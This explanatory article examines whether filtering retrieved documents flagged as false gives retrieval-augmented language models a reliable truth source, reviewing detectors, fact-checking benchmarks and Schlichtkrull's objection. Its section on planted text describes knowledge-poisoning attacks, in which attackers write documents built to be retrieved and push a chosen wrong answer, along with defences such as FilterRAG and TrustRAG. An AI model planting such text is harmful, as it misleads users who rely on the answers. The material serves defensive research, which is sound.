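# Does removing documents flagged as false give language models a reliable single source of truth?

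## What does it mean to remove false documents before a model answers?

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. It can answer many questions from that training alone, but the source of such an answer is hard to trace, and the knowledge behind it goes out of date. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* to address both problems, and it set new records on three question-answering tasks.

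Some of the documents that a search fetches are false. One remedy is to run them through a detector, a model that labels text as probably true or probably false, and delete whatever it flags before the language model reads the rest. In *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, Schlichtkrull (2024) objected that such filtering assumes a single source of truth, and proposed that models judge their sources as historians and journalists do.

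### From question to answer

Take the question "Who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics?" The answer is Wilhelm Röntgen, who received the prize in 1901 for discovering X-rays. A RAG system handles the question in four steps:

1. The question goes to a search component, the retriever.
2. The retriever scores the passages in some collection (an encyclopaedia, a news archive, the web) by how well each one matches the question.
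3. The system keeps the passages with the highest scores, often five or ten of them.
4. The system puts those passages and the question into the model's input, and the model writes an answer.

*A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes text generation without retrieval as a function, *y* = *f*(*x*), that turns an input *x* into an output *y*. Retrieval adds a second input, *D*, the set of documents the search returned, so the function becomes *y* = *f*(*x*, *D*). The dispute over filtering is about what a system may do to *D*.

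Suppose *D* holds two documents, one saying that Röntgen won the first Nobel Prize in Physics and the other saying that Einstein did. (Einstein won the prize for 1921.) The false document is retrieved because retrievers rank passages by how relevant their text is to the text of the question. BM25, an older method still widely used, scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. The Dense Passage Retriever, or DPR, turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers and ranks passages by how close their lists are to the question's. Neither method checks who won. "Albert Einstein won the first Nobel Prize in Physics" scores about as well as the same sentence with Röntgen's name, and it may well outrank a careful biography of Röntgen that doesn't mention the prize until its fifth paragraph.

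Yikang Pan, Liangming Pan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, measured how little false text it takes to mislead a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. They used 1,500 questions and 21 million Wikipedia passages, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write one fake document for each question. In the most damaging version, each fake restated the same wrong answer in ten different ways. The fakes made up about 0.01% of the collection. The systems were scored on exact match, the share of questions for which they give the reference answer. The score fell from 49.7% to 30.5% for a system that used the retriever DPR, and from 28.2% to 3.5% for one that paired the retriever BM25 with GPT-3.5. A human reader would have spotted the ten restatements more easily than the subtler fakes, but the retrievers scored them as excellent matches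 for the question.

Web search engines also use signals such as links from other sites, which reflect a page's standing more than its accuracy. Schlichtkrull searched Google for ten questions based on known misinformation, and each time the first page of results included a source that supported the false claim. In six cases, that source was the one fact-checkers had traced the claim to. These results can't be used to estimate how often this happens across the web, because Schlichtkrull had picked claims whose sources a search engine could easily find, but they do show that an ordinary search will give a model such pages.

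A model tends to follow a false passage in its input. Yu, Zhang and Feng (2024), in *Truth-Aware Context Selection*, gave multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions to Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small open model from Meta. With no added information, it chose correctly 56.7% of the time. A true statement in the input raised the figure to 88.8%, and a false one cut it to 10.3%. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are old models, and any current model's training data will mention Röntgen's prize many times, so a current model would probably answer the Nobel question correctly despite a false passage. The risk is greater on topics the model learned little about in training. Pan and colleagues repeated their test on questions about COVID-19 news, where reliable coverage in the collection was thinner, and in most comparisons the relative loss was larger than on the Wikipedia questions.

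### What a system can do with a doubtful document

A detector runs between the third and fourth steps. It gives each retrieved document either a label or a credibility score, which is a number for how much to trust the document. The system then has three options.

The system can delete a flagged document. In the Nobel case, the detector flags the Einstein document, the system deletes it, and the model receives only the Röntgen document. The model gets no sign that anything is missing. If the detector flags every document, the model can rely only on what it learned in training.

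A system can keep a flagged document and give it less weight instead of removing it. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) did this in two ways in *Why So Gullible?*. They made false documents by swapping the correct answer for another name of the same type, as Einstein replaces Röntgen here, and trained a detector to recognise them. In one system, they trained the detector jointly with the question-answering model, so that the model's internal representation of a document carried information about whether it looked altered, and the part of the model that writes the answer drew less on suspicious documents. For GPT-3.5, they added the detector's verdict to the prompt, so the model still received the flagged documents, along with a warning about them.

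Deletion is a special case of down-weighting. If each document carries a weight between 0 and 1, deletion allows only 0 or 1, and a threshold on the credibility score decides which. The remaining option is to show the user the disagreement, which changes the answer and leaves the input alone. The system would reply that one document names Röntgen and another names Einstein, and might add which it rates as better supported.

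Removing false documents is harder for a model than it sounds. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) divides handling a conflict into noticing that it exists, locating the exact passages that conflict, and giving a separate answer for each side. The models tested were good at noticing conflicts but struggled with the other two tasks. Better instructions helped them give separate answers, but locating the conflict stayed difficult. The conflicts were between a supplied text and what the model had learned in training, so the results apply only loosely to conflicts between two documents.

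The options differ most when the detector is wrong. Suppose it flags the Röntgen document by mistake. If the system deletes that document, the model has only the one naming Einstein, and nothing in its input shows that the sources disagreed. If the system down-weights the document instead, the model is more likely to answer Einstein, but Röntgen's name is still there, and the model's own memory may help it choose correctly. If the system shows the disagreement, the user gets both names and can check. However, the user has to do that checking even when the detector is right, and a reply that presents Röntgen and Einstein as rival candidates makes a settled question look open.

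### Two meanings of "single source of truth"

The phrase "single source of truth" comes from data management, where it is a term of praise. It means the one place where an organisation keeps the authoritative copy of a piece of data. A company might store each customer's address in one database that billing, shipping and support all use, instead of keeping three copies that may stop matching. When a customer moves, someone corrects one record and every department has the new address. This makes the data consistent but not necessarily accurate, since a mistyped address is now wrong everywhere. However, the company controls the record, knows who may change it, and can always phone the customer to check.

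Schlichtkrull uses "single source of truth" for something that nobody set out to build. In a RAG system with a filter, it is the data behind the detector's verdicts, either the labelled examples that trained the detector or the store of evidence it checks claims against. Suppose the detector checks documents against one encyclopaedia. If the encyclopaedia names Röntgen, the filter removes the Einstein document, as intended. If the encyclopaedia has the error, the filter removes the Röntgen document and would remove ten more like it from ten different publishers. The search may draw on thousands of sources, but one body of data determines which of them the model can use. Unlike a company with its address book, the filter's operator has no special authority over who won a Nobel Prize, and often has no customer to ring for confirmation.

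An engineer may want every answer to agree with one vetted reference, but Schlichtkrull objects that a filter imposes such a reference without anyone having argued that it deserves that role.

### Where the dispute came from

Schlichtkrull's paper is mainly about short texts on a publisher's ownership, funding and record, which a person or a model can use to judge what that publisher says. The remark about a single source of truth takes up a few lines in its review of related work and responds to a survey, *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024).

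The survey sorts knowledge conflicts by where the two sides come from. If the search returns a Röntgen document and an Einstein document, the conflict is within the input. If it returns only the Einstein document but the model's memory contains Röntgen, the conflict is between input and memory. A model can also contradict itself, naming Röntgen or Einstein depending on how the user words the question. Schlichtkrull is concerned with conflicts within the input. Xu and colleagues group the remedies for these under "eliminating conflict" and "improving robustness".

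Schlichtkrull writes that these remedies "use a trained model to detect and remove 'unfactual' documents", citing as examples Chen and Shu (2023), *Combating Misinformation in the Age of LLMs*, and Vergho, Godbout and colleagues (2024), *Comparing GPT-4 and Open-Source Language Models in Misinformation Mitigation*. The objection is that, with such a filter, the detector's training data or evidence store determines what counts as true for the whole system. Historians and journalists, whose practice Schlichtkrull takes as the standard, consult several sources, weigh the reliability and leanings of each, and explain to readers where the sources disagree.

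This description doesn't fit the cited works. Chen and Shu surveyed misinformation detection methods that examine writing style, the way a story spreads on social media, or outside evidence. They don't propose a filter on retrieved documents. When they discuss retrieval, the retrieved text serves as evidence for checking a claim or as a remedy for a model's own fabrications. Vergho and colleagues compared several language models as misinformation classifiers by having them rate political statements and news articles for truthfulness. They didn't train the models for the task, and they mention web retrieval only as something further research might add. A classifier like theirs could become the detector in a RAG system, but they didn't build one. Xu and colleagues cite both works, but their chart of the field lists them among the causes of conflict, under misinformation, rather than among the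 solutions.

The remedies the survey does list are also a poor match. Its "eliminating conflict" category includes three models that detect contradictions between texts. Such a model can report that the two Nobel documents contradict each other, but not which one to remove. The same category includes two systems that do judge truth, one by checking text with tools such as Google Search and the other by combining many weak signals of credibility. As the survey describes them, neither removes the text it judges false. The "improving robustness" category covers the work of Hong and colleagues, who keep the doubtful document, and a method that rewords the question, searches again and checks whether the answers agree.

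Pan and colleagues would have been a better citation. They proposed putting a misinformation detector inside a question-answering system a year before Schlichtkrull wrote. But they trained it to tell machine-written passages from human-written ones, which is different from telling false from true. They reported how well it detected fakes, but not how the system answered once the fakes were removed.

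The closest fit to detecting and then removing false documents is the system that Yu and colleagues published in March 2024. It trains classifiers on statements labelled true or false, uses them to score the text in the model's input, and masks whatever falls below a threshold so that the model cannot use it. The system removes words or sentences rather than the whole documents that Schlichtkrull describes, so it could remove the false claim about Einstein and keep the rest of the page. Yu and colleagues tested it mainly on text they supplied themselves and left combining it with live search to later work.

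The objection therefore applies, but to far fewer systems than "the mentioned mitigation strategies" suggests. The system of Yu and colleagues also shows how narrow the basis for removing a document can be. Its classifiers use the internal activity of the same language model that is about to answer, and they consult no encyclopaedia or other outside evidence. Whether a document that says Röntgen is kept or removed depends on a set of labelled examples and what that model has already learned.

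## How does a detector decide that a document is false?

A detector has to compare a document with something else, because it can't observe the event the document describes, such as the award of the prize in 1901. The main designs differ in what they use for the comparison.

| Design | What the detector examines | What stands in for the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Whether the text resembles examples labelled false | The labels in the training data |
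| Evidence check | Whether a trusted store supports each claim | The contents of the store |
| Comparison of documents | Whether the retrieved documents support or contradict one another | Their agreement, or a model's view of which side is right |
| Site list | Who published the document | The opinion of whoever wrote the list |
| Planted-text detection | Whether someone seems to have written the text to steer the model | Nothing: the detector looks for manipulation, not error |

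Many systems combine two or three of these.

### Training on altered documents

A classifier needs many examples of true and false documents. Hong and colleagues made theirs by swapping answers in Wikipedia passages retrieved for Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. The swapped answers included people's names, places, organisations, dates and numbers. They labelled passages with a swap "altered" and the rest "original".

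These labels record whether the researchers altered a passage, which isn't quite the same as whether it is false. An unaltered passage is labeled true even if Wikipedia is wrong. A swap can also leave a sentence true by accident, as when "Mark Twain" replaces "Samuel Clemens" as the author of *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*.

The detector is a single layer of artificial neurons added to the encoder of an existing question-answering model, Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD). The encoder turns each document, together with the question, into lists of numbers, and FiD's decoder uses the lists for all the documents to write an answer. The detector takes the numbers for one document and outputs a probability that the document is altered. One layer is enough because the encoder is trained along with the detector and learns to put the relevant information into those numbers.

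Training reduces a total error, or loss, with three parts: *L* = *L*(answer) + *L*(classify) + *L*(contrast).

- The answering loss is −log *p*(*y* | *H*), where *y* is the correct answer and *H* is the encoder's output for all the documents. It is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability.
- The classification loss is the average penalty for mislabelling a document, and a confident mistake costs more than a hesitant one.
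- The contrast loss compares the documents retrieved for one question and rewards the detector for scoring the altered ones above the originals. Altered documents are a minority, so without this term a classifier could do fairly well by calling nearly everything original.

The detector's output is passed to FiD through the shared encoder and to GPT-3.5 in the prompt, and no documents are removed. Hong and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to find the altered documents itself. The table gives exact-match scores on the test questions, in per cent, with five documents per question.

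| Share of documents altered | 0% | 15% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 63.3 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 30.6 |
| FiD with detector | 63.2 | 51.8 | 45.6 | 36.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.2 | 45.0 | 37.8 | 24.2 |
| GPT-3.5, finding altered documents itself | 54.2 | 45.6 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| GPT-3.5 with the detector's verdict | 56.3 | 49.2 | 41.6 | 28.6 |

The detector helped both models whenever there were altered documents, and barely lowered FiD's score when there were none. But it recovered only a small part of the loss. At the highest noise level, GPT-3.5 scored lower with the documents and the detector than the 36.8% it scored with no documents at all.

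The main reason is that the detector missed many altered documents. When 25% of the documents were altered, its precision was 95.8% and its recall was 64.8%. At those rates, if 250 of 1,000 documents were altered, it would correctly flag about 162 of them, miss 88, and wrongly flag about 7 originals. Hong and colleagues add that each miss is more damaging because GPT-3.5 tends to follow whatever is in its prompt. GPT-3.5 was much worse as a detector, with a precision of 32% and a recall of 51%. Flagging documents at random would have given a precision of 25%.

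Averaged over the three noise levels on a sample of development questions, FiD scored 38.2% without a detector, 43.0% with the classification loss added to the answering loss, and 44.3% with all three losses. The classification loss therefore accounted for most of the improvement.

The detector also improved answers to altered versions of TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions it had not seen in training. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that the detector doesn't depend on memorised shortcuts. However, the documents again came from Wikipedia and the same swapping procedure produced the alterations, so the falsehoods differed less from those in training than the questions did.

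In 27.5% of the name-swapped documents that Hong and colleagues checked by hand, the new name did not fit the context. One document replaces Roy Raymond, the founder of Victoria's Secret, with Patrick Denham but still mentions his wife, Gaye Raymond. A detector could learn to spot such mismatches without learning anything about falsehood. The researchers therefore built a second test set, MacNoise, by having GPT-4 rewrite passages so that they supported a different answer. For this test they trained the detector on rewrites by a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo.

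On the MacNoise version of Natural Questions, the detector had 96% to 98% precision and 63% to 69% recall, about as good as on the swaps. It improved FiD's score by only 1 to 2 points and GPT-3.5's by 5 to 9. On the MacNoise version of TriviaQA, with 35% of the documents altered, the detector raised GPT-3.5's score from 43.0% to 53.1%, still well below the 64.1% it reached without documents. The detector needed training on both swaps and rewrites to handle both, an early hint that such classifiers may do poorly on unfamiliar text.

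### Looking claims up, and looking publishers up

A detector that checks evidence splits a document into separate claims, searches a trusted store for passages on each, and uses a model to judge whether the passages support it. For example, a page on Röntgen might state that he was born in 1845, discovered X-rays in 1895 and won the Nobel Prize in 1902. The first two claims would pass and the third would fail, because he won the prize in 1901. The system could then remove that date and keep the rest of the page.

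*MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a checker of this kind, VeriScore, to grade finished answers, though the same steps could screen documents. VeriScore runs a Google search for each claim and labels the claim supported, unsupported or, if the search results don't settle it, insufficient. A filter would need a rule for insufficient claims, since deleting them loses whatever is too new or too obscure for the store to cover, and keeping them lets through any falsehood the store doesn't address. Using Google as the store widens the coverage, but the filter then treats the top search results as the truth, and Schlichtkrull's searches show that those results can include the source of a false claim.

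Using a site list takes much less work, because the system needs only a document's web address. It drops pages from barred sites or accepts pages only from approved ones. This can remove accurate pages from barred sites and keep mistakes from approved ones.

Eletter and colleagues use a softer version that grades each type of site from 0 to 1. Wikipedia gets 0.90, government and university sites 0.80, major news outlets 0.70, other .org addresses 0.65, ordinary .com addresses 0.50 and forums 0.20. These grades are rough, and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* scores lower than an unknown group with a .org address because its own address ends in .com. The grade plays only a small part in their system, but a filter that deleted everything below 0.60 would remove *Britannica* and keep the unknown group.

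### Signs that someone planted the text

Some documents are deliberately false. An attacker who can edit a public page or add a file to the collection a system searches may write a text designed to be retrieved for a specific question and to promote a specific answer. Such texts can have unusual statistical features, which a detector can look for without knowing the right answer.

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) built two such filters in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The simpler one, FilterRAG, has a small language model answer the question from one retrieved document at a time. It then calculates the document's frequency density, which is the number of times words related to the question or that answer occur, divided by the number of different words in the document. Planted texts tend to score high because they concentrate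 on the question and the attacker's answer. FilterRAG deletes any document that scores 0.2 or more.

FilterRAG deletes a document that consists only of the sentence "Albert Einstein won the first Nobel Prize in Physics", because all nine words appear in the question or the answer, which gives it a density of 9/9, or 1. It also deletes the true sentence "Wilhelm Röntgen won the first Nobel Prize in Physics", which has the same density. It would probably keep a long biography of Röntgen, since most of the words have nothing to do with the prize. It would also keep a long article with an honest mistake in the middle.

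The other filter, ML-FilterRAG, feeds frequency density and three other measurements to a small classifier trained on planted and genuine texts. One of the three is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text.

The tests used 100 questions from each of three standard sets and an attack called PoisonedRAG. On MS MARCO, a set built from web searches, GPT-4 answered 85.1% of the questions correctly with clean documents and 17.3% under attack. FilterRAG raised accuracy under attack to 84.0%, and ML-FilterRAG raised it to 84.9%. The filters were less effective with the smaller Llama 3. It answered 66.7% correctly with clean documents, compared with 50.9% under attack with FilterRAG and 56.5% with ML-FilterRAG.

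FilterRAG's results depend heavily on its threshold. When Edemacu and colleagues lowered it to 0.1, planted texts made up only 0.5% of what GPT-4 received, but accuracy fell to 62.4% because the filter also deleted genuine documents. At 0.5, planted texts made up 76.5% and accuracy was 28.0%. Half of the retrieved texts were planted, which favoured an aggressive filter. In ordinary use nearly all documents are genuine, so wrongful deletions would matter more. The researchers tested only this kind of attack.

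*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a different sign, similarity between documents, because the documents an attacker plants for the same question tend to resemble one another. It converts each retrieved document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sorts the documents into two groups by similarity, and looks for a group whose members are suspiciously similar. Before removing that group, it checks that the documents share a lot of wording, so that it doesn't discard genuine documents grouped with a single planted one. Three newspapers printing the same agency report might also look suspiciously similar. Zhou and colleagues found that perplexity alone was a poor sign, because the values for planted and genuine texts overlapped heavily.

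Other defences run small classifiers on the retrieved text or examine the model's internal activity as it responds. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) notes that both approaches depend on the system recognising planted text before it affects the answer, and that attackers can adapt to a known detector.

### A model as the judge

The grouping step in TrustRAG does little against a single planted document, so a second stage judges the remaining documents largely by whether they agree with what the language model learned in training. The model first generates information about the question from its training. It then compares this with the documents, groups the information that agrees, and discards what looks malicious or irrelevant. Finally, it selects either its own information or the documents as the basis for its answer.

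On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 26% of questions correctly without a defense when one of the five retrieved documents was planted. Grouping alone raised this to 43%, and both stages of TrustRAG together raised it to 82%. When all five were planted, the model scored 2% without a defense and 83% with TrustRAG. It had scored 70% with no documents, so its memory alone could account for most of the 83%. TrustRAG took about twice as long per question as ordinary retrieval.

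A detector that relies on a language model's memory works well on questions whose answers the model has already learned. But if a company changed presidents last week, the accurate news report conflicts with the model's memory, and the detector may discard it.

*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses a model as judge, but gives it arguments to assess first. The system, WinnowRAG, sorts the retrieved documents into ten groups by content and gives each group to a separate copy of the language model, which answers from those documents alone. Another copy, the critic, identifies which answers agree, and the system merges the groups that produced them. The copy assigned to each remaining group then gives an answer with evidence and reasoning. The critic either chooses a final answer or names the groups it judges to be wrong, in which case another round begins.

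WinnowRAG can keep some of the documents behind a rejected answer. It merges the rejected group with the nearest surviving one, then keeps the documents that are closer to the surviving group's centre than to the rejected group's, by a margin it calculates from the average distances. In the Nobel case, the critic might reject the group behind the answer "Einstein", but a page in that group about the early history of the prize could still move to the group behind "Röntgen".

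With Llama 3 8B, WinnowRAG answered 66.8% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 62.1% for the best competing method that needed no extra training and 46.6% for the model without documents. Accuracy rose from 60.3% after one round of argument to 66.8% after three and 67.4% after four, then fell to 67.2% after five. With the larger Llama 3 70B on TriviaQA, WinnowRAG scored 81.6%, only one percentage point more than the model without documents, which scored 80.6%.

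These experiments used whatever the search returned, with no falsehoods added. They mostly test how well the system handles irrelevant or unhelpful documents, and are a much weaker test of whether the critic can tell a convincing falsehood from the truth. The critic is also the same model as the copies it judges, so it is likely to share their factual errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the system can inherit inaccuracies from the underlying model.

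### Agreement among the documents

MIRAGE, the system of Eletter and colleagues, relies more on the documents themselves. Its premise is that true claims tend to recur across independent sources, while false ones tend to contradict one another and the true ones. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the retrieved documents into sentences and treats each sentence as a claim.
2. It pairs claims from different documents that share enough words, and a small language model judges whether one claim supports the other, contradicts it or does neither. The result is a graph, with claims as points and these relations as links.
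3. It runs extra searches on up to eight leading claims, adding words such as "myth" and "correction" to find evidence against them.
4. It gives each claim a score and removes claims, one by one, for as long as each removal improves the total of the scores plus support minus contradiction.
5. It decides whether the surviving claims are reliable enough to use. If they are, the model answers from them alone. If not, it gets no retrieved text and answers from memory.

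The score for a claim is log(1 + *n*) + 0.5*t* + 0.3*r*, where *n* is the number of claims that support it, *t* is the grade of the site it came from, and *r* is how well its document matched the question. One supporting claim adds log 2, or about 0.69. Differences in site grade change the score by at most 0.35, so a single independent supporting claim outweighs any of them.

A worked example by Eletter and colleagues uses six passages on Alan Turing, three of them false. Passages from *Britannica* and Wikipedia give the same dates of birth and death, support each other, and score 1.22 and 1.40. A true passage from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* about the Turing machine has no support from other passages and scores 0.64. A false passage claiming that Turing led the Manhattan Project also has no support and scores 0.34. The true passage scores higher than this false one only because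 of the site grades, which the researchers set at 0.80 and 0.20 for the example. With equal grades, the false passage would score slightly higher, and MIRAGE would need the contradictions in the graph to remove it.

MIRAGE lets the model use the documents only if contradictions make up no more than 98% of the remaining links, a loose limit, and the claims come from at least two different sites. For the main test, GPT-4o-mini rewrote retrieved web passages to add errors, such as moving the International Criminal Court from The Hague to Geneva. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini's answers, averaged over four sets of questions that call for long answers. The score combines how many of an answer's claims VeriScore finds supported with whether the answer contains enough of them. The last row gives the share of questions for which MIRAGE let the model use the documents.

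| | No passages altered | Half altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 85.3 | 53.9 | 39.9 |
| MIRAGE | 87.6 | 83.4 | 78.0 |
| Documents used | 87.2% | 48.6% | 0% |

Without any documents, the model scored 75.9. When every passage was altered, MIRAGE always relied on the model's memory. Eletter and colleagues attribute the remaining 2-point gain to a more cautious prompt. The result for half-altered passages is better evidence that comparing documents works, because the score was well above the model's score from memory alone. Even then, MIRAGE didn't use the documents for about half of the questions.

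Eletter and colleagues ran TrustRAG on the same material. With all passages altered, it averaged 39.6 with GPT-4o-mini, no better than ordinary retrieval. They were promoting a rival system and may not have tuned TrustRAG for long answers. But lightly edited web pages on different aspects of a subject don't form the tight clusters that TrustRAG's first stage is designed to detect, and its second stage evidently didn't make up for that.

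The test suited MIRAGE in that GPT-4o-mini altered each passage separately, so two false passages seldom had the same error. Websites, however, often copy from one another. If ten sites repeat the same wrong date for Röntgen's prize, each copy can be supported by up to nine others. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that MIRAGE may treat misinformation repeated across sources as trustworthy.

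## How often is the detector right?

Researchers tested most of the detectors described so far on falsehoods they had created. Claims that people actually circulate are harder to judge because many are half true or leave out who said what and when, and some concern events too recent for anyone to have checked.

### Scores on real claims

An early test used LIAR-New, a set of 1,957 statements rated by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) introduced the set, using ratings published after September 2021, when most of GPT-4's training data ended, so that the model couldn't simply reproduce verdicts from its training data. Vergho and colleagues report macro F1 scores of 60 to 68, mostly near 65, for GPT-4 when it sorted the statements into true and false without searching for evidence. F1 combines precision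 and recall into a score from 0 to 100, and macro F1 averages that score over the labels, so a detector gains little by giving every claim the most common label. With two labels, random guessing scores 50 or somewhat less.

The older GPT-3.5 scored 63.2 with one prompt and 54.5 with a near-paraphrase of it. A filter built on that model would have deleted different documents depending on how an engineer worded the prompt.

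Part of the difficulty was missing context. Three annotators found 449 of the 1,957 statements impossible to judge without more information. Pelrine and colleagues give the example "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing which senator. A whole document usually supplies this context, but a detector that splits the document into separate claims can lose it.

In later contests, systems had to find evidence on real claims and choose a verdict. The best system scored 63% in 2024 (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*) and 33% in 2025 (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025, *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*).

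The test changed between 2024 and 2025, so the halved scores don't mean that fact-checking systems became half as good. The 2025 claims were newer, and the organisers allowed only openly available models that could run on a single graphics processor in a minute or less per claim. In both years a verdict counted only if the evidence behind it was good enough, but the organisers changed how they scored the evidence. The 2024 measure compared its wording with a reference, and the results had almost no correlation with human ratings. In 2025, a language model checked how many facts in the reference the evidence covered, and the results agreed moderately well with human ratings. Ullrich and Drchal (2025), in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, give both scores for four leading 2025 entries. Their own winning system scored 41% on the old measure and 33% on the new one. Another entry had the highest old score of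 the four, 46%, but scored only 24% on the new measure.

Neither 63% nor 33% is therefore the share of verdicts that were right. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that *HerO*, the system that came second in 2024, gave the right verdict on 75.2% of AVeriTeC claims when only the verdict was scored. ClaimCheck's own system, which uses a small model with live web search, reached 76.4%, and GPT-4o working from memory reached 53.2%. A program that always answered "refuted" would have done better than GPT-4o, because false claims make up between 57% and 72% of each part of AVeriTeC.

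Web search helps a model most when it finds an existing ruling on the claim. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 to reproduce PolitiFact's ratings, which have six grades from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Without search, ordinary models had macro F1 scores of roughly 10 to 30. Web search added 50 points for GPT-4o, though 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score was 90. Each summary stated PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the first three results for 96% of claims. That score therefore mostly shows that a model can find and copy a ruling, and is little evidence of how well it would judge claims that nobody has ruled on.

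In *CommunityFact*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on claims from Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers attach to misleading posts on the social network X. GPT-5.5 turned posts and notes from 2025 into nearly 16,000 separate claims about politics and finance in five languages. A claim counted as false if the note refuted it and true if the note supported it. The table gives macro F1 on the roughly 3,600 most recent claims.

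| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first | Searching the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| Grok-4.3 | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 |

Reasoning without evidence helped two of the models and slightly hurt the other, while searching helped all three. GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash are small, cheap models, and much stronger ones have come out since, so these figures probably understate what a detector can do now. But scores on this test have little room to improve, because Singh and colleagues agreed with the labels 90.3% of the time when they judged a sample of the claims themselves. Some of the disagreements were over questions on which careful people can reach different verdicts, such as the status of Kashmir.

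Current models come close to perfect on the narrower task of checking scientific claims. *SciTrue* (2026) describes the leading entry in a contest on this task. A mixture of models reached 93.5% on the practice data, and adding GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 raised this to 96.2%. The claims came in pairs, and the system used the pairing as a clue, which a filter reading a single web page can't do. The team also found that the order in which the organisers released the claims revealed the labels, and had to correct for this.

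### Why style is a poor guide to truth

A classifier that doesn't look anything up relies only on the text and what it learned in training. False news often uses capital letters, outrage and vague sources. A classifier can learn to recognise that style, but false claims don't have to be written in it.

Pelrine and colleagues found signs of this problem in RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that researchers often train as a classifier. They trained it on an earlier collection of PolitiFact statements, and it scored 65% on new statements from that collection, about the same as GPT-4. When both models sorted English news articles into three grades of truthfulness, GPT-4 was right on 71% and RoBERTa on 50%. On LIAR-New, GPT-4 did worst, as expected, on the statements that annotators had found impossible to judge, but RoBERTa did better on those than on the clear ones. RoBERTa can't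 have been checking facts there, and Pelrine and colleagues suspect it had learned patterns in PolitiFact's data that go with false ratings.

Language models make it easy to change the style of a false story while keeping its false claims. In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, Chen and Shu (2023) had ChatGPT rewrite false news stories in a more convincing, "serious, calm and informative" style without changing the content. Ten people recruited online judged news items by reading alone. They spotted 40.7% of the false stories written by humans and 24.2% of the rewritten ones. They spotted only 9.6% of the stories ChatGPT produced when asked just to write a piece of news, for which it invented the names, dates and figures. Chen and Shu found that automatic detectors could also have more trouble with the machine-written versions. The human test was small, and it measured only how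 many false items people caught, so a reader who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. Still, the same people judged both the original and rewritten stories, and they caught far fewer of the rewritten ones.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, trained a detector to catch false rewrites. In one of their examples, a police officer at the site of an explosion says that the cause isn't yet known. In the false version, which is just as sober in tone, a city inspector blames a badly sealed gas line. One model produced such rewrites while another learned to detect them, and over five rounds the first model received feedback on what had made its rewrites detectable.

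Ma and colleagues measured the detector by ROC-AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen true article as more believable than a randomly chosen false one. A coin flip would score 50%. Given only the article, the trained detector scored between 60% and 68%, depending on which model wrote the training fakes. With three related news articles for comparison, it scored between 74% and 76%. On fakes by GPT-5.3 Instant, which wrote none of the training fakes, it scored about 69% with the related articles and 61% without. The detector is small and was compared only with other small models, so a leading model with a search engine might do much better.

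When the related articles had little wording in common with the article under test, the detector scored 60.9% with or without them. When they had more in common, they raised its score by 9 to 11 points. A false detail is therefore easier to catch in a widely reported story than in one that only one outlet has covered.

Every true article in RADAR's training data came from a news outlet, and every false one came from a language model. A detector can do well on such data by learning to recognise machine-written prose, as Pan and colleagues' detector was designed to do. It would then tend to delete accurate pages drafted or polished with a chatbot and keep false ones written by people. This shortcut would be less useful if the training data also included true articles rewritten by a model.

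### New events and thin evidence

A detector that relies on memory has no information about events after its training. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) assembled 25,000 claims from 104 fact-checking organisations and found that models did worse on claims published after their training data ended. Some of the difference may arise because the training data included fact-checks of the older claims. If so, the scores on older claims are too high, and the scores on newer claims better indicate how a filter would perform on today's news.

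Search can supply recent facts only once someone has published them. In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 737 news events from November 2025, had a language model write 4,392 claims about them, and had people check the claims. They gave 22 models evidence that ended three days before each event made headlines, on the day it did, or three days after. Human reviewers considered 84% of the claims impossible to settle with the earliest evidence and 34% with the latest. The researchers had meant most of that 34% to be ambiguous. The best model overall scored 72.4%.

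Models did badly when they had to judge from early evidence whether a claim would turn out to be true. Capable models did better when "ambiguous" counted as a correct answer, but a filter that can only keep or delete a document has no way to mark it as ambiguous.

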